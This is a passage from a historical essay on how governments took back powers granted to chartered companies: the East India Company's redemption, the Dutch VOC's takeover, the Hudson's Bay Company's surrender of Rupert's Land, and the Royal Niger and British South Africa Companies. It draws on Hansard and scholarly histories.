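Access to office changed much less. The Act of 1833 had declared that no Indian should be barred from a post because of religion, birthplace, descent or colour, but this had little effect on senior appointments. The Crown kept the open examination of the 1850s, but held it in London, on subjects taught in British schools and universities. Only one Indian, Satyendranath Tagore, passed before 1869. Parliament acknowledged the problem in 1870 by letting the government appoint some Indians without the examination.

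In 1861 Parliament allowed the governor-general to add members from outside the government to his council when it made laws, and the first appointees included three Indians. They could discuss only the bills in front of them, because an earlier council of officials and judges had questioned government policy and ministers did not want that to happen again.

For most people, the same officials went on collecting much the same taxes. Those taxes now also had to pay for a larger European garrison and for suppressing the rebellion, which added roughly £40 million to India's debt. Crown rule did not prevent famine, and about a million people died in Orissa in 1866 after officials were slow to bring in rice.

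### Paying off the shareholders

After 1858 the Company existed mainly to pay its dividend. It kept its shareholder records and a small board of directors, and India paid its office costs. In March 1873, according to Hansard, the Commons told the Speaker to give the Company formal notice that Parliament would redeem the stock on 30 April 1874, the earliest date the 1833 agreement allowed.

The Company's last dispute with the government was about the security fund. According to Hansard, shareholders objected to handing over the fund before they had been paid, and ministers changed the bill to meet their main complaint. The fund held about £7.5 million, but £12 million was due. The government told Parliament that it would borrow the remaining £4.5 million against Indian revenue at 4 per cent. India would pay about £180,000 a year in interest instead of £630,000 in dividends, saving £450,000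 a year.

The *East India Stock Dividend Redemption Act 1873* let shareholders exchange their stock for other securities instead of cash. A family that had held £100 of stock since 1834 had received £420 in dividends and now got another £200. The Duke of Argyll, the secretary of state for India, told the Lords that the Company was "only a shadow" but still a heavy burden on India, according to Hansard. His bill dissolved the Company on 1 June 1874.

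## The Dutch East India Company: bankruptcy and takeover by the state

The Dutch state began with much stronger legal control over its East India Company, the VOC, than England had over its own. The VOC's 1602 charter let a federal assembly settle disputes among the directors, confirm senior appointments in Asia and change its terms at renewal. The assembly rarely used these powers against the directors, many of whom also governed Dutch cities. The state took over the VOC only in the 1790s, after a war made the company insolvent and a revolution drove its political allies from office.

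### A charter with strong controls

The Dutch Republic was a league of seven provinces fighting Spain for independence. Each province had an assembly, called its States, and sent delegates to the States General, which handled war and foreign affairs. From 1595 merchants in several cities formed separate firms to trade with Asia. The firms bid up the price of spices there and undercut one another at home. Johan van Oldenbarnevelt, the chief official of Holland, the richest province, pressed the firms to merge into one company strong enough to fight Spain and Portugal in Asia.

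The resulting charter (translated in Reynders and Gerritsen, 2009, *A Translation of the Charter of the Dutch East India Company*) set up six local chambers under a central board of seventeen directors. For 21 years nobody else could sail from the Republic to Asia, whether round the Cape of Good Hope or through the Straits of Magellan. The company could make treaties with Asian rulers in the name of the States General, build forts, keep soldiers, and appoint governors and judges. The charter does not quite say that the company could make war, though historians usually include this among its powers. It does explain how to share out ships captured from Spanish or Portuguese attackers, and the company probably needed no clearer permission, since it had forts and soldiers and the Republic was already at war.

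The company's governors and soldiers swore loyalty to the States General as well as to the company, and its fleet commanders had to report to the States General when they came home. If the directors could not agree on important business, the States General decided for them. The British government had no comparable hold over its own East India Company until 1784. The States General charged 25,000 guilders for the charter and invested the money in the company, so it was also a small shareholder.

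*An Admiralty for Asia* (Gelderblom, de Jong and Jonker, 2010) argues that the charter made the directors answer mainly to the States General and left the shareholders almost powerless. But the States General mainly wanted the company to fight Spain and Portugal, and took less interest in how the directors managed the money. Two clauses, neither of which had any effect, entitled provinces and cities to see figures on cargoes and sales if their inhabitants had invested 50,000 guilders or more.

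The state also waived the charter's main financial test, which required the directors to publish full accounts in 1612 and let investors take their money out. *The Formative Years of the Modern Corporation* (Gelderblom, de Jong and Jonker, 2012) shows that the original plan was to pay for each fleet from the sales of earlier ones, but the company had spent heavily on forts, soldiers and ships that stayed in Asia. It could not repay everyone and carry on. The States General sided with the directors, and the 6.4 million guilders that investors had subscribed for ten years became permanent capital.

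### Directors and mayors

VOC directors served for life, which was unusual for a public post in the Republic. When one died, the others in his chamber proposed three candidates and the provincial States chose among them. In Holland, which had five of the six chambers, the States left this choice to the mayors of the chambers' cities. VOC directors often held political office themselves, whereas the English company had to win or buy friends in Parliament. *Trading States, Trading Places* (Adams, 1994) finds that at least ten of the Amsterdam chamber's first 36 directors held city office. Andries Bicker, several times mayor of Amsterdam, was a director from 1641 until he died in 1652, and his brother Jacob had been one for the previous thirty years.

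*Shareholder Activism at the Dutch East India Company 1622* (De Jongh 2010) describes a campaign around the first renewal of the charter, in 1622, by shareholders who owned almost 40 per cent of the capital. They accused the directors of enriching themselves and of failing to account for 21 years of business. In one pamphlet, they also proposed that the state should run the company's wars, courts and forts and leave the merchants to trade. This would in effect have returned the company's governing powers to the state twenty years after it had granted them, but the States General did not adopt the plan.

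The States of Holland banned one of the pamphlets and offered 400 guilders for the name of its author or printer. The States General renewed the charter for another 21 years with some reforms: directors would retire in rotation, large shareholders would help to nominate new ones, and a committee of nine shareholders would examine the accounts and advise the board. The shareholders then asked for the nine to have votes on the board. Six of the seven provinces agreed, but Holland vetoed the change. Holland paid at least 59 per cent of the federal budget, so the other provinces could not easily override it.

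The reforms that passed relied on the directors they were meant to restrain. Directors now needed permission from a public authority, such as the city magistrates, to sell goods to the company, but many directors were magistrates. In Amsterdam, the directors invited only shareholders close to them to choose the chamber's members on the new committee. They kept refusing to show their books to the auditors, and in 1624 they removed the books and declared the matter closed.

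The States General had told the directors to cooperate but gave up in 1625 because it needed their help abroad. The company had captured two French ships, and relations with France would suffer unless the company paid damages. Dutch diplomats in England had also run up bills that they expected the company to pay.

The ties between directors and mayors explain Holland's veto better than they explain this retreat. Most of the other provinces had supported the shareholders, and they had no chamber and few directors to protect. They gave way because the Republic had come to depend on the company. The shareholders also stopped protesting, because the company was acquiring monopolies in nutmeg, cloves and cinnamon that funded good dividends.

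At later renewals the state sought money more than reform. According to About the North's *Verenigde Oostindische Compagnie*, the company paid 1.5 million guilders in 1647 for a charter lasting until 1672. The writer Pieter de la Court wanted to abolish the trading monopolies. *The Company They Keep*, a Leiden University thesis, quotes a rhyme of his in which the directors do a sum, keep the one for themselves and leave the shareholders the zero. In about 1684 Coenraad van Beuningen, a statesman and one of the company's directors, called the company "not only a trading company but also a state".

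### The cost of ruling and the hidden debt

The VOC was the largest company of its time. Koot (2017) estimates in *The VOC, the Dutch East India Company, 1602-1799* that it operated more than 1,500 ships and employed over a million people during its existence. Its share of the tonnage leaving Europe by the Cape route peaked in the 1710s, when it sent out more shipping than all its European rivals together (Marcuzzi and Terzi, 2026, *Outsourcing the final frontier*).

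The company's government grew faster than its trade. It fought three wars over the succession to the throne of Mataram, the main kingdom on Java, and each time gained territory or influence that it then needed garrisons to maintain. By the late eighteenth century, its governor-general at Batavia, now Jakarta, ruled more people than lived in the Netherlands. Phillips and Sharman report that for most of the century the growing costs of government and garrisons exceeded the company's revenue from trade.

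Outsiders could not easily see the problem. The company kept one set of books in the Netherlands and another in Asia, and never combined them into a single statement of profit and loss. It did not publish its accounts, so investors judged it by its dividends, which stayed generous even when the company had to borrow. Much of the borrowing was short-term, and the company repaid it when the next fleet came home and it had sold the cargo.

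This system failed when Britain declared war on the Republic in December 1780, mainly over Dutch trade with Britain's enemies. The British captured many of the company's ships and several of its trading posts, and the ships still in Asia could not safely sail home. Without cargoes to sell, the company could not repay its lenders. Its direct losses are usually put at about 43 million guilders, nearly seven times its original capital. The States of Holland had to guarantee new loans, and in 1783 the Republic sent a squadron of its own navy to defend the company's possessions. The peace of 1784 let British ships sail freely among the Spice Islands, which the company had spent more than a century trying to close to competitors.

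Attempts to reform the company had begun before the war. In 1749 it made William IV, the Prince of Orange and the Republic's leading political figure, its chief director, but he died two years later and little changed. After the war Holland used its loans to get its own supervisors onto the board. In 1791 the Republic sent commissioners to Asia to cut costs and corruption. Their leader, Sebastiaan Nederburgh, had been the company's lawyer, and at Batavia he sided with the officials he was supposed to investigate.

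Marcuzzi and Terzi blame the failure of reform on the close ties between the company and the political elite. This is convincing for the years when the company was profitable. By the late 1780s, however, the company also owed more than it could hope to repay, and honest directors would have faced the same debt. Parliament rescued the English company in 1773 with a loan on strict conditions and was repaid within five years, but the VOC's rescuers had little prospect of getting their money back.

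### The takeover of 1795–1799

In January 1795 a French army and Dutch revolutionaries overthrew the old government and founded the Batavian Republic. William V, the last Prince of Orange to lead the old Republic, fled to England and told the colonial governors to admit British troops. Within just over a year the British held the Cape, Ceylon, Malacca, Ambon and the Banda Islands, partly by agreement and partly by force.

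The new government dismissed the company's directors and in March 1796 replaced them with its own committee. The committee ended most of the work outside Amsterdam and dismissed many employees. It also stopped using the company's ships and hired others through a Danish firm so that they could sail under a neutral flag. The constitution of 1798 transferred the company's possessions and debts to the state and made the colonies subordinate to the Netherlands. The charter lapsed on 31 December 1799.

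Historians date the takeover differently because it happened in stages. Marcuzzi and Terzi say that the state nationalised the company in 1795, and van Rinsum, in a study of Dutch colonial rule, says that it ceased to exist in 1796. *The East Indies*, an encyclopedia article, dates the takeover to 1799, when the charter ended. The directors lost control in 1796, and only legal formalities remained after that.

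Estimates of the company's final debt also vary, but it was probably well over 100 million guilders. The Batavian Republic had already promised France an indemnity of 100 million guilders in 1795, and it was also paying for a French army on its soil. Along with the company's debts, it took over a trade that the war had almost stopped and territories that were partly occupied by the British.

Legally, the state reclaimed the powers it had granted the company for a limited time. It removed the people who held them and let the grant expire. This required no court case or purchase, and the company kept nothing.

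The state mostly inherited a failed firm. It had been able to change or end the charter at every renewal since 1622, but it acted only when nobody had much reason to defend the company. Insolvency alone did not remove the directors. They stayed in office for more than ten years after the war with Britain, supported by public credit, until the revolution removed the governing families who had protected them. But a profitable VOC might well have survived the revolution, because the new government was desperate for money and could have sold the company another renewal, as the old government had done.

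### The people under Dutch rule

For many people in the Indonesian archipelago, the company's rule had been disastrous. In 1621 its governor-general, Jan Pieterszoon Coen, conquered the Banda Islands, then the world's only source of nutmeg. Most of the roughly 15,000 inhabitants died, fled or became slaves, and the company brought in other enslaved people to work the plantations. Adams argues that sharing sovereignty with a company made such violence easier, because the States General could deny knowledge of it. Elsewhere in the Spice Islands, the company cut down clove trees to keep prices high. On Java it worked through local rulers, who made farmers deliver coffee and other crops at prices the company set.

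The takeover changed little at first, and the company's officials in Batavia stayed in their posts. According to van Rinsum, the Dutch government set up a commission in November 1802 to advise on how to run the colonies' trade and government for the greatest prosperity and the most benefit to the Republic's trade. One member, the former company official Dirk van Hogendorp, wanted to end forced deliveries and give Javanese farmers rights to their land. Another member, Nederburgh, opposed him, and the commission recommended keeping forced deliveries of coffee.

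Britain occupied Java from 1811 to 1816, then returned it along with most of the other Dutch possessions in the archipelago, but kept Ceylon and the Cape. The restored Dutch government ruled more intensively than the company had. It fought a war on Java from 1825 to 1830 in which about 200,000 Javanese died, many from hunger and disease. It then made villages grow sugar, coffee and indigo for export, in theory on a fifth of their land but often on more. The profits helped pay off the VOC's old debts, so Javanese farmers bore much of the cost of the company's failure.

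## The Hudson's Bay Company: territory given up for payment

The Hudson's Bay Company was still profitable when it surrendered its powers of government in 1870, whereas the VOC had little left but debts by the time the Dutch state took it over. The Hudson's Bay Company gave up its powers in return for money and land from Canada, and stayed in business for another 155 years.

### A territory defined by rivers

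On 2 May 1670 Charles II granted a charter to his cousin Prince Rupert and 17 other investors. The charter, reproduced in the *Charter and Supplemental Charter of the Hudson's Bay Company*, gave them a monopoly on trade in all the waters reached through Hudson Strait, in what is now northern Canada. It also made them "true and absolute Lords and Proprietors" of the lands along those waters, except any that another Christian ruler's subjects already possessed. The rent was two elks and two black beavers, due only when the King or his heirs visited the territory. The company could hold courts, build forts and make war on non-Christian peoples, and its powers of government closely matched those Charles had given the East India Company in 1661. The grant was perpetual, so the company never had to seek renewal.

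Nobody in London knew how far inland the rivers ran. The company later claimed all the land they drained, an area known as Rupert's Land. Moore (2026), in *The HBC Charter Comes Home*, puts it at 40 per cent of present-day Canada. The Cree, Anishinaabe, Inuit and other nations who lived there had not ceded any of it.

### Power through trade

For its first 150 years the company hardly tried to govern these nations. It depended for its furs on Indigenous hunters and traders, who could sell to its competitors from Montreal instead. It was also weak. The French captured most of its posts in the late seventeenth century, and it recovered them only through a peace treaty in 1713. According to History Today's *Hudson's Bay Company*, its founders never had the wealth or parliamentary lobby of the East India Company. Even in 1857, when its trade reached the Pacific, it had only about 1,200 agents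 among an Indigenous population of 300,000, according to the colonial secretary's figures in Hansard's *Commons Chamber*.

The company's main source of power was credit. Its traders advanced ammunition, tools and cloth to hunters, who repaid them in furs the next spring. The credit helped families through bad seasons but tied them to one post. Where the company had no competitor, it set the prices of both furs and goods. Lord Bury, an MP who wanted to end its monopoly, argued in 1858 that people who needed its ammunition to hunt were "completely at the mercy" of the company, according to Hansard.

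The Hudson's Bay Company's most serious competitor was the North West Company of Montreal, which had no charter but built trading posts far inland. In 1812 Lord Selkirk, a large shareholder in the Hudson's Bay Company, founded a farming colony on the Red River, across the North West Company's supply routes. In 1816 the colony's governor and about twenty of his men died in a fight at Seven Oaks. Selkirk then hired discharged soldiers, seized the North West Company's base at Fort William, and imprisoned the sheriff who came to enforce a fine.

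The Hudson's Bay Company and the North West Company merged in 1821 under the former's name and charter. The Crown also licensed the merged company to trade alone in the country west of Rupert's Land. William Gladstone, the future prime minister, compared the deal to two railway companies that quarrel and then agree to work together. The deal gave the company the effective monopoly that the charter had never secured. It also removed the opponent most likely to challenge the charter in court. The North West Company had paid eminent lawyers for opinions that the charter was invalid, but after the merger its partners shared in the charter's benefits.

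The monopoly was weakest at Red River, where most people were Métis, a people of mixed Indigenous and European descent with a distinct culture. In 1849 the company prosecuted a Métis trader, Pierre-Guillaume Sayer, for dealing in furs, but let him go unpunished while an armed crowd waited outside the courtroom. After that it largely stopped enforcing the monopoly there.

### The 1857 inquiry and the untested charter

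The company's western licence was due to expire in 1859. In February 1857 the colonial secretary, Henry Labouchere, asked the Commons for a committee to examine all the company's territories before he decided whether to renew the licence. Sir George Simpson, who ran the company's business in North America, told the committee that the land was too cold and foggy to settle. A member then read out passages from Simpson's own travel book that praised the land for farming.

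The committee concluded that the districts most suitable for farming, on the Red and Saskatchewan rivers, should go to the Province of Canada (now southern Ontario and Quebec). *Red River*, a House of Commons collection of petitions, quotes the report's statement that the company's authority there would "entirely cease". Most of the committee wanted the company to keep the colder north. Labouchere feared that open competition there would wipe out the fur-bearing animals and cause bloodshed, and nobody had offered to pay for a government to prevent it.

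It was still unclear whether the company owned what it was supposed to give up. Critics argued that France had claimed the region before 1670, so Charles might have given away land that was not his. They also doubted that a king could create a trading monopoly without Parliament, which had confirmed the charter in 1690 for only about seven years. Gladstone added that even a valid grant might cover only the land near the bay. Robert Lowe, another MP, answered that the Crown could not fairly use a defect in its own title against people who had relied on its grant. He also pointed out that later treaties and Acts of Parliament had recognised the charter.

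No court ever decided whether the charter was valid. In 1749 the government's lawyers advised against disturbing a charter that nobody had challenged for so long. A century later the Commons asked for legal steps to test it, but the colonial secretary instead asked the company to describe its rights and got his lawyers to approve the description. He then told Alexander Isbister, a critic of the company who was working his way through university, that he could sue at his own expense. In 1857 the attorney general, Sir Richard Bethell, told Labouchere, by then colonial secretary, that using quo warranto against such a charter would be "tyrannical". Parliament had taken a similar view of the use of quo warranto against London in 1683.

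The Crown also had a practical reason to avoid a lawsuit. Labouchere had gathered from leading lawyers that the company's title to the land was probably good and its monopoly probably void. If they were right, the Crown could defeat the monopoly in court and gain very little, because the company, as landowner, could still keep rival traders off its land.

Ministers therefore expected to negotiate, and the Hudson's Bay Company was unusually willing to do so. In July 1858, as Parliament was completing the Act that ended the East India Company's rule, Lord John Russell told the Commons that the East India Company had "a certain pride of dominion" and patronage to defend, whereas the Hudson's Bay Company wanted only its profits. On the price, Lowe argued that Parliament owed a company nothing for taking back powers of government but should pay fairly for any damage to the company's business.

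### The surrender of 1869–1870

The transfer took another twelve years. Britain did not want to pay for land that would go to Canada, and Canada was also reluctant to pay because it thought it already owned the land. In 1865, the Legislative Council of the Province of Canada was still considering a claim to everything in the region that France had held in 1763.

Two changes made a sale easier. In 1863 most of the company's stock passed to new owners through a London finance company that promoted the land's value for settlement as well as the fur trade. American influence over the Red River settlement was also growing. The settlement traded mainly through Minnesota, and petitioners reported in 1862 that the state's legislature was moving to annex it. In 1865 British ministers agreed that Canada could pay the company with a loan guaranteed by Britain. Two years later the Province of Canada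 united with Nova Scotia and New Brunswick to form the Dominion of Canada, under an Act that provided for adding Rupert's Land.

Parliament worded the *Rupert's Land Act, 1868* (Department of Justice Canada) to avoid the old question of whether the company's charter rights had ever been valid. The Act covers all rights "granted or purported to be granted" by the charter, so the Crown could accept their surrender without settling that question. It also barred any charge on British public funds and let the company continue trading.

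Two Canadian ministers, George-Étienne Cartier and William McDougall, negotiated in London with Sir Stafford Northcote, the company's governor, who had recently been secretary of state for India. The colonial secretary, Lord Granville, set out the main terms in March 1869. The final terms appear in Department of Justice Canada's *Rupert's Land and North-Western Territory*.

Canada paid the company £300,000, about a fifth of what the United States had paid Russia for Alaska in 1867. The company kept its posts and could choose up to 50,000 acres around them. For fifty years it could also claim one-twentieth of any land opened to settlers in the "fertile belt", which stretched from Lake Winnipeg to the Rocky Mountains and from the American border to the North Saskatchewan River. The parties would draw lots for the company's share so that it could not pick the best land. Canada promised not to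 tax the company more heavily than other businesses. It also took over all responsibility for compensating Indigenous peoples for land that settlers needed.

The land was worth far more than the cash, since the company's share of the fertile belt eventually came to about seven million acres. Paying in land suited a new country with little money. It also gave the shareholders a reason to want Canadian rule to succeed, because their land would be worth little unless settlers came. The East India Company's shareholders, by contrast, received a fixed income from Indian taxes no matter how India fared.

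### The Red River Resistance

Nobody asked the roughly 12,000 people of Red River to approve the sale, although some of them had wanted to join Canada. A petition for Canadian protection had gathered 595 signatures in 1857. In January 1867 a public meeting called for union with the other colonies, but even these supporters of union wanted its conditions "submitted for the approval of the people". The memorial that followed had only 84 signatures, many of them merchants', and may not have represented the Métis majority.

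In the autumn of 1869, before the transfer, Canadian surveyors began marking out square lots across land the Métis used. Armed Métis led by Louis Riel stopped the survey. They also turned back McDougall, whom Canada had chosen as the territory's first governor, and in November they occupied the company's headquarters at Upper Fort Garry.

*Responsible government in the Dominions*, a history of colonial constitutions, calls Riel's followers "rebels", but it is hard to say which government they were rebelling against. The company signed the deed of surrender on 19 November, but the Crown had not yet accepted it, and Canada refused to pay or take charge until the settlement was calm. McDougall nevertheless proclaimed himself governor on 1 December. The company's local governor was seriously ill and had no troops. In March 1870 the Colonial Office asked the government's law officers whether the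 Queen could send soldiers into Rupert's Land while the charter was still in force.

The company's small staff had let it govern cheaply, but also made the transfer dangerous. When the Crown took over India in 1858, it also took over the East India Company's army and thousands of its officials. Canada had bought the right to govern Rupert's Land, but the territory had hardly any government to take over.

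Riel formed a provisional government, which sent delegates to Ottawa with a list of demands. In March 1870 the provisional government executed Thomas Scott, a prisoner from Ontario, and many Ontarians demanded revenge. The Canadian government still negotiated. In May its Parliament created the small province of Manitoba around Red River, with an elected assembly, protection for the French language and 1.4 million acres for the children of Métis families. The Crown accepted the company's surrender of Rupert's Land on 22 June, and the territory joined Canada on 15 July. British and Canadian troops arrived in August, and Riel fled.

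Canada had planned to rule the settlers through an appointed governor and council, but the resistance won them a province. The Métis gained much less from the promise of land. Officials took years to distribute the land, speculators bought many of the claims, and many families moved west. In 2013 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that the government had failed to carry out the land grant as the honour of the Crown required.

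Canada also had to deal with the First Nations, whose land the company had sold without their agreement. It signed Treaty 1 with the Cree and Anishinaabe of southern Manitoba in 1871, and ten more treaties followed over the next fifty years. The official texts describe the land as surrendered, but, as Moore explains, First Nations leaders have always said they agreed to share it. In the talks for Treaty 4 in 1874, the Saulteaux leader Pasqua pointed to a company trader and said his people wanted the £300,000.

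### What the company kept

The state took back the right to govern and ended whatever remained of the company's legal monopoly, but did little about its economic power. The company kept nearly everything that made money, and in much of the north its post was still the only shop and the only source of credit. Hunters there dealt with the same traders as before, but the company no longer had any duty to provide courts or keep order.

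The company also kept political connections. Donald Smith, one of its senior officers, went to Red River as Canada's commissioner during the resistance and entered the Canadian Parliament in 1871. He became the company's governor in 1889 and was also Canada's representative in London from 1896.

Moore thinks that by the 1860s the company did not want to govern and lacked the skill to do it. This probably explains why the surrender was so easy to negotiate.

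Over the next century the company sold its prairie land and built a chain of department stores, opening the first in Winnipeg. It moved its headquarters from London to Canada in the 1970s. It later gave its archives to the province of Manitoba and about 28,000 historical objects to the Manitoba Museum, but kept the original charter in a sealed case in a Toronto office tower.

The stores lost money for years, and in March 2025 the company sought protection from its creditors and began to liquidate. The last stores closed that June. The retailer Canadian Tire bought the company's name and its well-known striped design for $30 million. The charter was due to be auctioned until two wealthy Canadian families, the Westons and the Thomsons, offered $18 million for it and promised to give it to four public museums and archives.

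The charter arrived at the Manitoba Museum in June 2026. *HBC Royal Charter welcomed in ceremony at Manitoba Museum* (Bickis, 2026) quotes Ovide Mercredi, a former national chief of the Assembly of First Nations: "our lands were not empty, our nations were here." Phil Fontaine, another former national chief, calls the grant a "land swindle" and thinks the Canadian government should have bought the charter and entrusted it to First Nations. In November the four institutions began a public consultation on access to the charter and how to teach people about it. They are starting with meetings for Indigenous people in five cities and will then survey the whole country, according to *Public asked to shape future of Hudson's Bay royal charter* (Deschamps, 2026).

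## The Royal Niger and British South Africa Companies: buyout and handover

Between 1881 and 1889 Britain chartered four new companies to govern territory in Borneo and Africa, reviving a form of rule that had looked finished in the British Empire by 1870. By then the Crown had governed India for twelve years, and the Hudson's Bay Company had just given up Rupert's Land. Britain bought out one of the new companies, the Royal Niger Company, after less than fourteen years. Another, the British South Africa Company, governed for more than thirty years and kept valuable mineral rights until 1964.

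### Why Britain went back to company rule

In the 1880s France, Germany and Portugal were claiming land in Africa. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, the European powers agreed that a state claiming new territory on the African coast needed enough authority there to protect existing rights and free trade. British ministers wanted to keep rivals out of some regions but did not want to ask Parliament for money to govern them. A company could sign treaties with African rulers, hire police and absorb the losses, and Britain could then claim the territory.

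Britain revived company rule because it was unwilling to pay for direct rule. It already ruled India directly and could have ruled the lower Niger the same way, so the weakness that Phillips and Sharman see behind the first company-states does not explain the revival. Company rule also made expansion easy to overlook. In an 1899 debate, recorded in Hansard's *Royal Niger Company Consolidated Fund*, the Liberal leader Sir Henry Campbell-Bannerman complained that it enlarged the country's responsibilities without the country "being really aware of what is being incurred in its name".

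Officials also believed that a charter would give them more control. By this time anyone in Britain could form a company without permission by registering it. In 1889 the Colonial Secretary reasoned that if the mining magnate Cecil Rhodes and his partners did so, they might cause a conflict that British troops would have to finish. To get a charter, they would have to accept conditions. The Privy Council's *In re Southern Rhodesia* (1919), a ruling on the British South Africa Company's land claims, quotes this reasoning.

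Both charters, printed in The London Gazette, set stricter conditions than those of the seventeenth century. A minister could object to a company's dealings with foreign powers or its treatment of Africans, and the company then had to comply. Neither company could set up a trade monopoly. The Crown could revoke the Niger charter whenever this seemed "expedient". The South African charter was harder to end. The Crown could change its public provisions only after 25 years and every ten years after that, unless the company had substantially broken the charter's terms or failed to advance the interests it was chartered to serve.

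### The Niger treaties and the monopoly

George Goldie merged the British firms trading on the lower Niger in 1879, then undercut his remaining rivals, two of them French, until they sold their businesses to him in 1884. Britain could therefore tell the Berlin Conference that only British traders occupied the river. Goldie's company received its charter in July 1886.

On paper, the Royal Niger Company's powers came from local rulers, as the diwani in Bengal had. The charter recognised 37 treaties, and the company eventually had between 300 and 400. Under the standard wording, read out in the Commons in 1899 and recorded in Hansard's *Royal Niger Company Bill*, a ruler ceded his whole territory for ever. In return, the company promised not to interfere with local laws or take private property without agreeing a price. A ruler who kept his laws and his people's land could reasonably think he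 had made an alliance rather than given up his country. Some probably wanted an ally, since Flint's *Sir George Goldie and the Making of Nigeria* shows how Goldie exploited rivalries between African rulers.

Some treaties also made rulers promise to deal with outsiders only through the company. This was hard to reconcile with the ban on monopoly, and the company's customs rules had much the same effect. It charged duties and licence fees, and decided where ships could stop to trade or take on fuel. The company paid duties too, but to its own government. In 1887 other traders paid about £3,000 of the £52,000 it collected in duties and licences. By 1897 they paid £232 out of nearly £94,000, and none of the £232 was on exports. John Dillon, an Irish MP, used these figures to argue that the company had wiped out its competitors. The figures also show that very few competitors were left by 1887,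 because Goldie had bought most of them before he got the charter.

Ministers knew about the monopoly. The prime minister, Lord Salisbury, wrote that the company had established one while staying strictly within its charter rights. The charter had a clause against monopoly, but the clause did little because the company could set the rules for everyone else's trade.

### Brass, France and the buyout

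The people of Brass, in the Niger delta, had long bought palm oil inland and sold it to Europeans on the coast. They lived just outside the Royal Niger Company's territory, so its customs border cut them off from their markets. In January 1895 they attacked the company's base at Akassa. They killed some of its African employees and later killed and ate captives. British forces then destroyed Brass towns.

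The Crown's administrator in the region had written that the company had deprived Brass of its means of subsistence. Sir Edward Grey, a junior foreign minister, instead blamed the opening of the interior to general trade, which had ended Brass's monopoly (Hansard). The customs figures do not support him, since almost nobody but the company was trading there. Grey also admitted that no official had looked into Brass's grievances before the attack (Hansard). A British commissioner investigated afterwards, and the company offered to readmit Brass traders to some markets. The plan needed the agreement of their king, Koko, who refused to meet British officials (Hansard).

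The revolt embarrassed the government, but rivalry with France did more to end the company's rule. In 1897–98 French and British forces were competing for territory west of the Niger, and a clash could have started a war. Ministers did not trust a trading company's officers to avoid war, so they sent a frontier force under British command. The Treasury was now paying for the defence the company was supposed to provide, and the territory had two administrations.

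France and Britain settled the border in June 1898. According to *Europe and Africa*, a history of colonial rule, Salisbury asked the Treasury on 15 June 1899 to relieve the Royal Niger Company of its political powers, and Goldie had agreed terms by 30 June. The company's rule ended on 1 January 1900.

The Chancellor of the Exchequer, Sir Michael Hicks Beach, gave the Commons this breakdown of the £865,000 price, as Hansard records:

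| Amount | What it paid for |
|---|---|
| £300,000 | Redeeming the territory's £250,000 debt at a 20 per cent premium |
| £300,000 | The company's past spending on government beyond its customs revenue, with interest |
| £150,000 | Land and mineral rights, and disruption to its business |
| £115,000 | Public buildings, a steamer, boats, weapons and stores |

The company also received half of any mineral royalties from a large part of northern Nigeria for 99 years. The area included the Jos Plateau, which became an important source of tin, so the concession was less minor than it had first looked.

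Hicks Beach argued that the company had spent freely on government because it expected to stay. If it had known it would lose the territory, he said, it would have spent only what its trade required. But the Crown could revoke the company's charter at any time, so the company had little reason to expect to stay.

The second £300,000 was the weakest item. Dillon called the deficit it covered "bogus", because the company had made about half a million pounds from trade over the same years. He was probably too harsh, since the Foreign Office had checked the government accounts every year. But the company paid nearly all the duties itself, so lower duties would have increased both its trading profit and the deficit that taxpayers later paid off.

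Henry Labouchere pointed out that the Niger company's shares had risen from about £10 to £20 while it was negotiating. Dillon warned that the British South Africa Company would demand the same treatment, perhaps at a cost of £10 million. He moved to cut the Niger company's payment to £400,000, but Parliament paid the full sum.

Hicks Beach thought it would be a gross injustice to take away the company's position without generous terms. Ministers also wanted Goldie's cooperation, and they expected to charge the cost to the new territories instead of British taxpayers. But in 1904 a later Chancellor told MPs that Britain had recovered none of the money, because Northern Nigeria still could not cover its own expenses (Hansard (1904)).

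Hicks Beach denied that Britain was taking on new responsibilities. "All the responsibility rested upon us throughout," he said, and Britain was now acquiring the power to match. The Colonial Office took over the government of the Niger territories, and the people there gained neither power nor responsibility. Within a few years, British troops had conquered the northern emirates, which the company had dealt with mainly by treaty. The company went on trading, and its business later became part of Unilever.

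### The conquest of Rhodesia

Rhodes wanted the land north of the Limpopo river, where he hoped to find gold. Lobengula, king of the Ndebele, controlled most of it and dominated many of the neighbouring Shona. In October 1888 Lobengula gave Rhodes's agents the right to mine in his kingdom in return for 1,000 rifles, ammunition and £100 a month. The British South Africa Company received its charter a year later. Officials warned the company that the concession gave it no right to govern, and that it should make sure Lobengula would accept its police before sending them.

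Lobengula never gave the British South Africa Company general powers of government. In 1890 the company sent an armed column of settlers to occupy the Shona country anyway, and Britain declared a protectorate the next year. In 1893 Ndebele warriors raided Shona living around the company's settlement at Fort Victoria. The company used the raid to justify invading the Ndebele kingdom with volunteers it had promised land. They used machine guns to defeat much larger forces, and Lobengula died while fleeing.

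British ministers kept the company in charge rather than take over the government at that point, because it had paid for most of the war and already had staff in the country. An agreement of May 1894 let it tax, make laws and appoint officials, with ministers' approval. A commission then gave the Ndebele two reserves, on land so unsuitable that most of them never moved there.

### The Jameson Raid and closer supervision

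On 29 December 1895 Leander Starr Jameson, the company's chief official in Rhodesia, led about 500 men, most of them company police, into the Transvaal, an independent Boer republic with the world's richest goldfield. Jameson and Rhodes expected British residents of Johannesburg to rise against the government. The rising did not happen, and Boer forces captured the raiders within days. Most of the company's directors in London did not know about the plan. Joseph Chamberlain, the colonial secretary, almost certainly knew that Rhodes was preparing for a rising.

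With so many of the police gone, the Ndebele rebelled in March 1896 and the Shona in June. They had lost land and cattle, and the company had forced many of them to work for settlers. They killed about a tenth of the white population. British troops helped the company suppress the revolts, killing many more Africans and destroying their food.

Ministers did not revoke the charter for misconduct, though an unprovoked attack on a neighbouring state was surely sufficient grounds. If they had, they would have had to pay for governing a country that was at war and losing money, and a full inquiry might have exposed Chamberlain. Rhodes resigned as prime minister of the Cape Colony and left the company's board in June 1896, but he was a director again by 1898.

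The government tightened its supervision instead. It took command of the police, and in 1898 it created a legislative council that included elected settlers. According to *The political economy of Southern Rhodesia*, Rhodes proposed the settlers' seats when he feared losing the charter. The company accepted a supplemental charter in 1900. The draft, in the Public Record Office's *Supplemental Charter of British South Africa Company*, banned the company from keeping military police. The directors had to send ministers copies of all their decisions on government within eight days, and the colonial secretary could cancel any decision or dismiss a director who disobeyed. The Board of Control never had the power to dismiss the East India Company's directors.

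These powers would have been more useful before the raid. The original charter already let ministers object to the company's dealings with foreign powers, but Jameson had not told the ministers what he was doing.

### Who owned the land

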